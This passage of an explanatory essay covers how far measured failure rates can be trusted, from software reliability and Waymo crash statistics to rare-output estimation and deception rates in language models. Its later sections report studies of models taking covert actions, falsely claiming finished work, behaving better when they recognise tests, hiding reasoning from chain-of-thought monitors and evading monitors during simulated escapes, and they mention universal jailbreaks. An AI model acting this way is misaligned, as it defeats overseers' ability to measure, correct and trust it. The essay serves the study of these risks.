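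Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by assigning probabilities to the possible failure rates. Suppose we consider every failure rate equally plausible before the test. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. To reduce the chance of failure in the next hour to one in a billion, we would need about a billion hours without a failure. Someone with good reasons to expect a reliable program can start from a more favorable assumption, but those reasons have to come from outside the test.

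Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the reliability levels that anyone can scientifically justify as "relatively modest". Testing can still support demanding targets for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing would be enough for the same one-in-a-billion target if a system receives one input a day but engineers can test it at ten inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but accepts that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Ashmore also warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

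### A century without a contradiction

Logic has no close counterpart to a failure rate. Butler and Finelli point out that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and has a failure rate only because its surroundings feed it inputs at random. Mathematicians choose which proofs to write in Peano arithmetic (PA) by what interests them, not at random, and these proofs are a tiny and very unusual part of all possible proofs. So although mathematicians have worked with the axioms of arithmetic since the 1880s without finding a contradiction, that record is not equivalent to a long random test.

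A low failure rate would also be much less useful in logic. A chatbot that gives one false answer in a million is still useful, but a single contradiction in PA would make every sentence provable. For any given length, PA can prove that none of its own proofs up to that length reaches a contradiction. These guarantees get stronger as the length increases, and each covers every proof within its limit rather than estimating from a sample.

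A century without a known contradiction is still some evidence that PA is consistent. Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his system of logic in 1893, and Russell found a contradiction in it within a decade. PA has lasted much longer, even though people like Edward Nelson have tried to find a contradiction in it. How much confidence this justifies depends on how likely those people were to find a contradiction if there was one, and nobody knows how to calculate that.

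### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of what a failure rate can show, because they have driven far enough for theirs to be measured. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far they would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

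Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now covered about the distance in RAND's calculation. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Even with no deaths, 270 million miles would put the upper bound at 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, about the human average, so the distance is still too short to show much about deaths.

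Waymo's driving record is long enough to measure more common events. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. These are the company's own figures, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. At those rates, Waymo had about 64 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 200. Allowing for chance, a count of 64 is consistent with a true rate of about 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles, which is still far below 4.06.

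The average combines very different results from different cities. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the same study found that the crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but by only 35% in San Francisco. If Waymo moved cars from Phoenix to San Francisco, its overall advantage could shrink without any car becoming worse at driving. These figures don't show how the cars would perform in a city where they have never driven.

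On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered a construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It told Sataua that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed the crash rate. California's regulators were concerned about whether the cars could recognize a closure or an emergency vehicle and respond safely, which the crash rate did not measure.

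The software had also changed. Waymo had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, worked on fixes, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. The published crash figures end in June, so they do not cover the cars that drove into the closure in November. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says more generally that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw definite conclusions from miles driven earlier.

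Despite the freeway ban, the crash rate remains good evidence that, in the places and period it covers, people were less likely to be hurt in a crash with a Waymo than with a human driver.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A developer who cannot run billions of trials may still be able to estimate how often a rare failure occurs from fewer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of this problem. They tried to estimate how often small transformers would produce a particular token when given random inputs from a formally defined source. They chose tokens so rare that ordinary sampling with the same number of runs would usually miss them, and checked the estimates against the models' outputs on about four billion random inputs.

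Their more successful methods use importance sampling, which deliberately draws inputs likely to cause the failure and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a model fails only when two particular words appear together, and each appears independently in one input in 1,000. The failure rate is then one in a million, and 10,000 ordinary trials would probably produce no failures. If we instead generate inputs in which each word appears independently a tenth of the time, about 100 of 10,000 trials will fail. Each word is now 100 times too common, so the pair is 10,000 times too common, and we count each failure as 1/10,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 100/10,000 divided by 10,000 trials, or one in a million.

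The alternatives fit a simple statistical distribution to a model's internal activity and calculate how often that activity would lead to the rare token. Wu and Hilton scored each method by a penalty for inaccurate estimates. In two of their comparisons, the importance sampling methods had average penalties between 2.2 and 3.3. The best method based on internal activity averaged 3.8 in one comparison and 4.9 in the other, and always guessing the same probability averaged more than 6 in both.

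*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling needs the exact probability of every input, which nobody knows for real users. For the rarest failures, it often finds no triggering input and estimates their probability as zero. The methods based on internal activity tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, because extreme values are more common in a model's activity than the methods assume.

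The paper's own method splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Suppose we can score how close each input brings a model to failing. If one input in 100 reaches a first threshold, one in 100 of those reaches a second, and one in 100 of those causes a failure, the failure rate is one in a million. We can estimate each fraction from a few thousand suitable inputs. The method needs a score that rises before the failure occurs. A model trained to misbehave only when the input contains a secret password might show no such rise, because an almost correct password could have no effect.

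In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) ask the more practical question of how a model tested on thousands of queries will behave on millions. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. This probability can be tiny, but it is more informative than a single answer, which is either harmful or not. They then measure how the probability grows as queries get worse, for example from the worst one in 100 to the worst one in 1,000. On a suitable scale, these values lie close to a straight line, which they extend to forecast the probability for the worst query in a much larger set. They tested such forecasts for behaviors that included helping with dangerous chemistry, with up to a thousand times as many queries.

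Those successes support extrapolation over similar distances, but Butler and Finelli's warning about bug fixing applies to longer ones. Researchers can confirm a trend only over the range where they can observe failures. The test queries must also resemble the ones people will send later.

### Measured rates of deception

Published rates of deception range from under 1% to about 60%, largely because researchers have measured different things. The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues released in 2025, compares a model's answer when asked a question neutrally with its answer when it has a reason to lie. It treats the first answer as the model's belief and counts a contradiction of that belief as a lie. Leading models at the time lied in roughly 20% to 60% of cases. Some of the answers counted as lies may have been fiction, as the example of the secret agent in the White House illustrated.

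OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, measured how often models took "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of tests designed to tempt it. After training that taught it to reason about principles against scheming, the rate fell to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made it behave better, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

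OpenAI reported in August 2025 that, in conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic, 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses were deceptive, compared with 4.8% for o3. Deception included claiming to have finished work the model had not done. Another model labeled the responses by reading the written reasoning behind them, so the measured rate depends on how much that reasoning revealed. If that rate is accurate, a billion responses a day would include 21 million deceptive ones.

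In Mason and Anand's experiment, 24.2% of the unchecked responses were wrong. By their definition, this is a rate of dishonesty, regardless of what the models believed.

OpenAI has also tried asking models to report their own failures. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 write a second output after each answer, listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and saying whether it had followed them. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated on a task had no incentive to hide it in the confession. In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases.

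That figure is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. A 4.4% rate would mean that a model concealed 22% of its misbehavior if it misbehaved in 20% of cases, but only 5.5% if it misbehaved in 80%. A model can also confess only to failures it recognizes, so its confessions will miss honest mistakes.

Some kinds of dishonesty are easier to count. In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released RealityTest, a benchmark that measures whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked. It covers text and speech, and five languages. The testers know they are dealing with an AI, so they can check its answer without first working out what it believes.

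### When a measured rate does not carry over

A failure rate applies to new cases only if they resemble the tested ones. Ordinary changes can end that resemblance, as Waymo's new software did, and so can people who deliberately look for failures. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, reported that testers had got around the safeguards of every system they examined. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. This is an improvement, but the time measures the attacker's effort rather than the share of queries that go wrong.

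The 3/n calculation also shows how repeated attempts help an attacker. If an attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate that is reassuring for ordinary users may therefore offer little protection against someone who automates the attempts.

Measured failure rates can also mislead when a model recognizes tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the concern that a model may appear cooperative in testing and behave differently in deployment. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have used models to help debug the systems that evaluate those same models. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but recognized 9,000 of them and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 1,000 show how it behaves when it does not recognize a test, so the bound on its failure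 rate is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If it recognized every test, the results give no bound. The developer usually does not know how many tests the model recognized.

Labels can be wrong too, and for strategic deception, few cases have known labels to check them against. Suppose a system deceives in 0.1% of conversations, and a monitor catches every case but also raises a false alarm in 1% of honest conversations. It will flag about 1.1% of conversations, and ten in eleven of those will be honest. A monitor that misses failures makes the failure rate look too low. If it catches each failure with probability d, then n trials without an alarm show only that the rate is below about 3/(d × n). For a monitor that catches a tenth of failures, that bound is ten times as high as for one that catches them all.

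### Monitors that catch less

Recent evidence suggests that d is falling for some important monitors. An AI agent is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) describes AISI's pre-release tests of leading models. It reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

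Developers often use one model to monitor another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, describes three changes. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving particular content out of it when told to. When told to escape from weakly protected simulated environments, they also evaded a monitor that saw only their actions, and did so more often than earlier models. This last comparison counted only runs in which a model made an attempt, which excluded most of one model's runs because it refused.

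The study does not measure how often models hide their reasoning in real use without being told to. Its test results are also harder to interpret because models often considered whether they were being evaluated. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

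OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can solve more without written reasoning. Further training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, can make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. This matters for OpenAI's safety cases because the company describes monitorability as one of their core pillars.

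One response is to monitor what happens inside the model. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components that people can interpret and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons included that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to, and that incidents in which models had attacked real systems needed investigation. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into text has worked better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on this method, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

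Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

A full explanation of a model might have let researchers infer how it would behave in situations they had never tested. A monitor offers less, because its users still need examples of known failures to measure how often it misses them. Developers can create some by training small models to misbehave in specific ways, but they would still have to assume that the monitor catches about the same share of failures in a larger model that nobody trained to misbehave.
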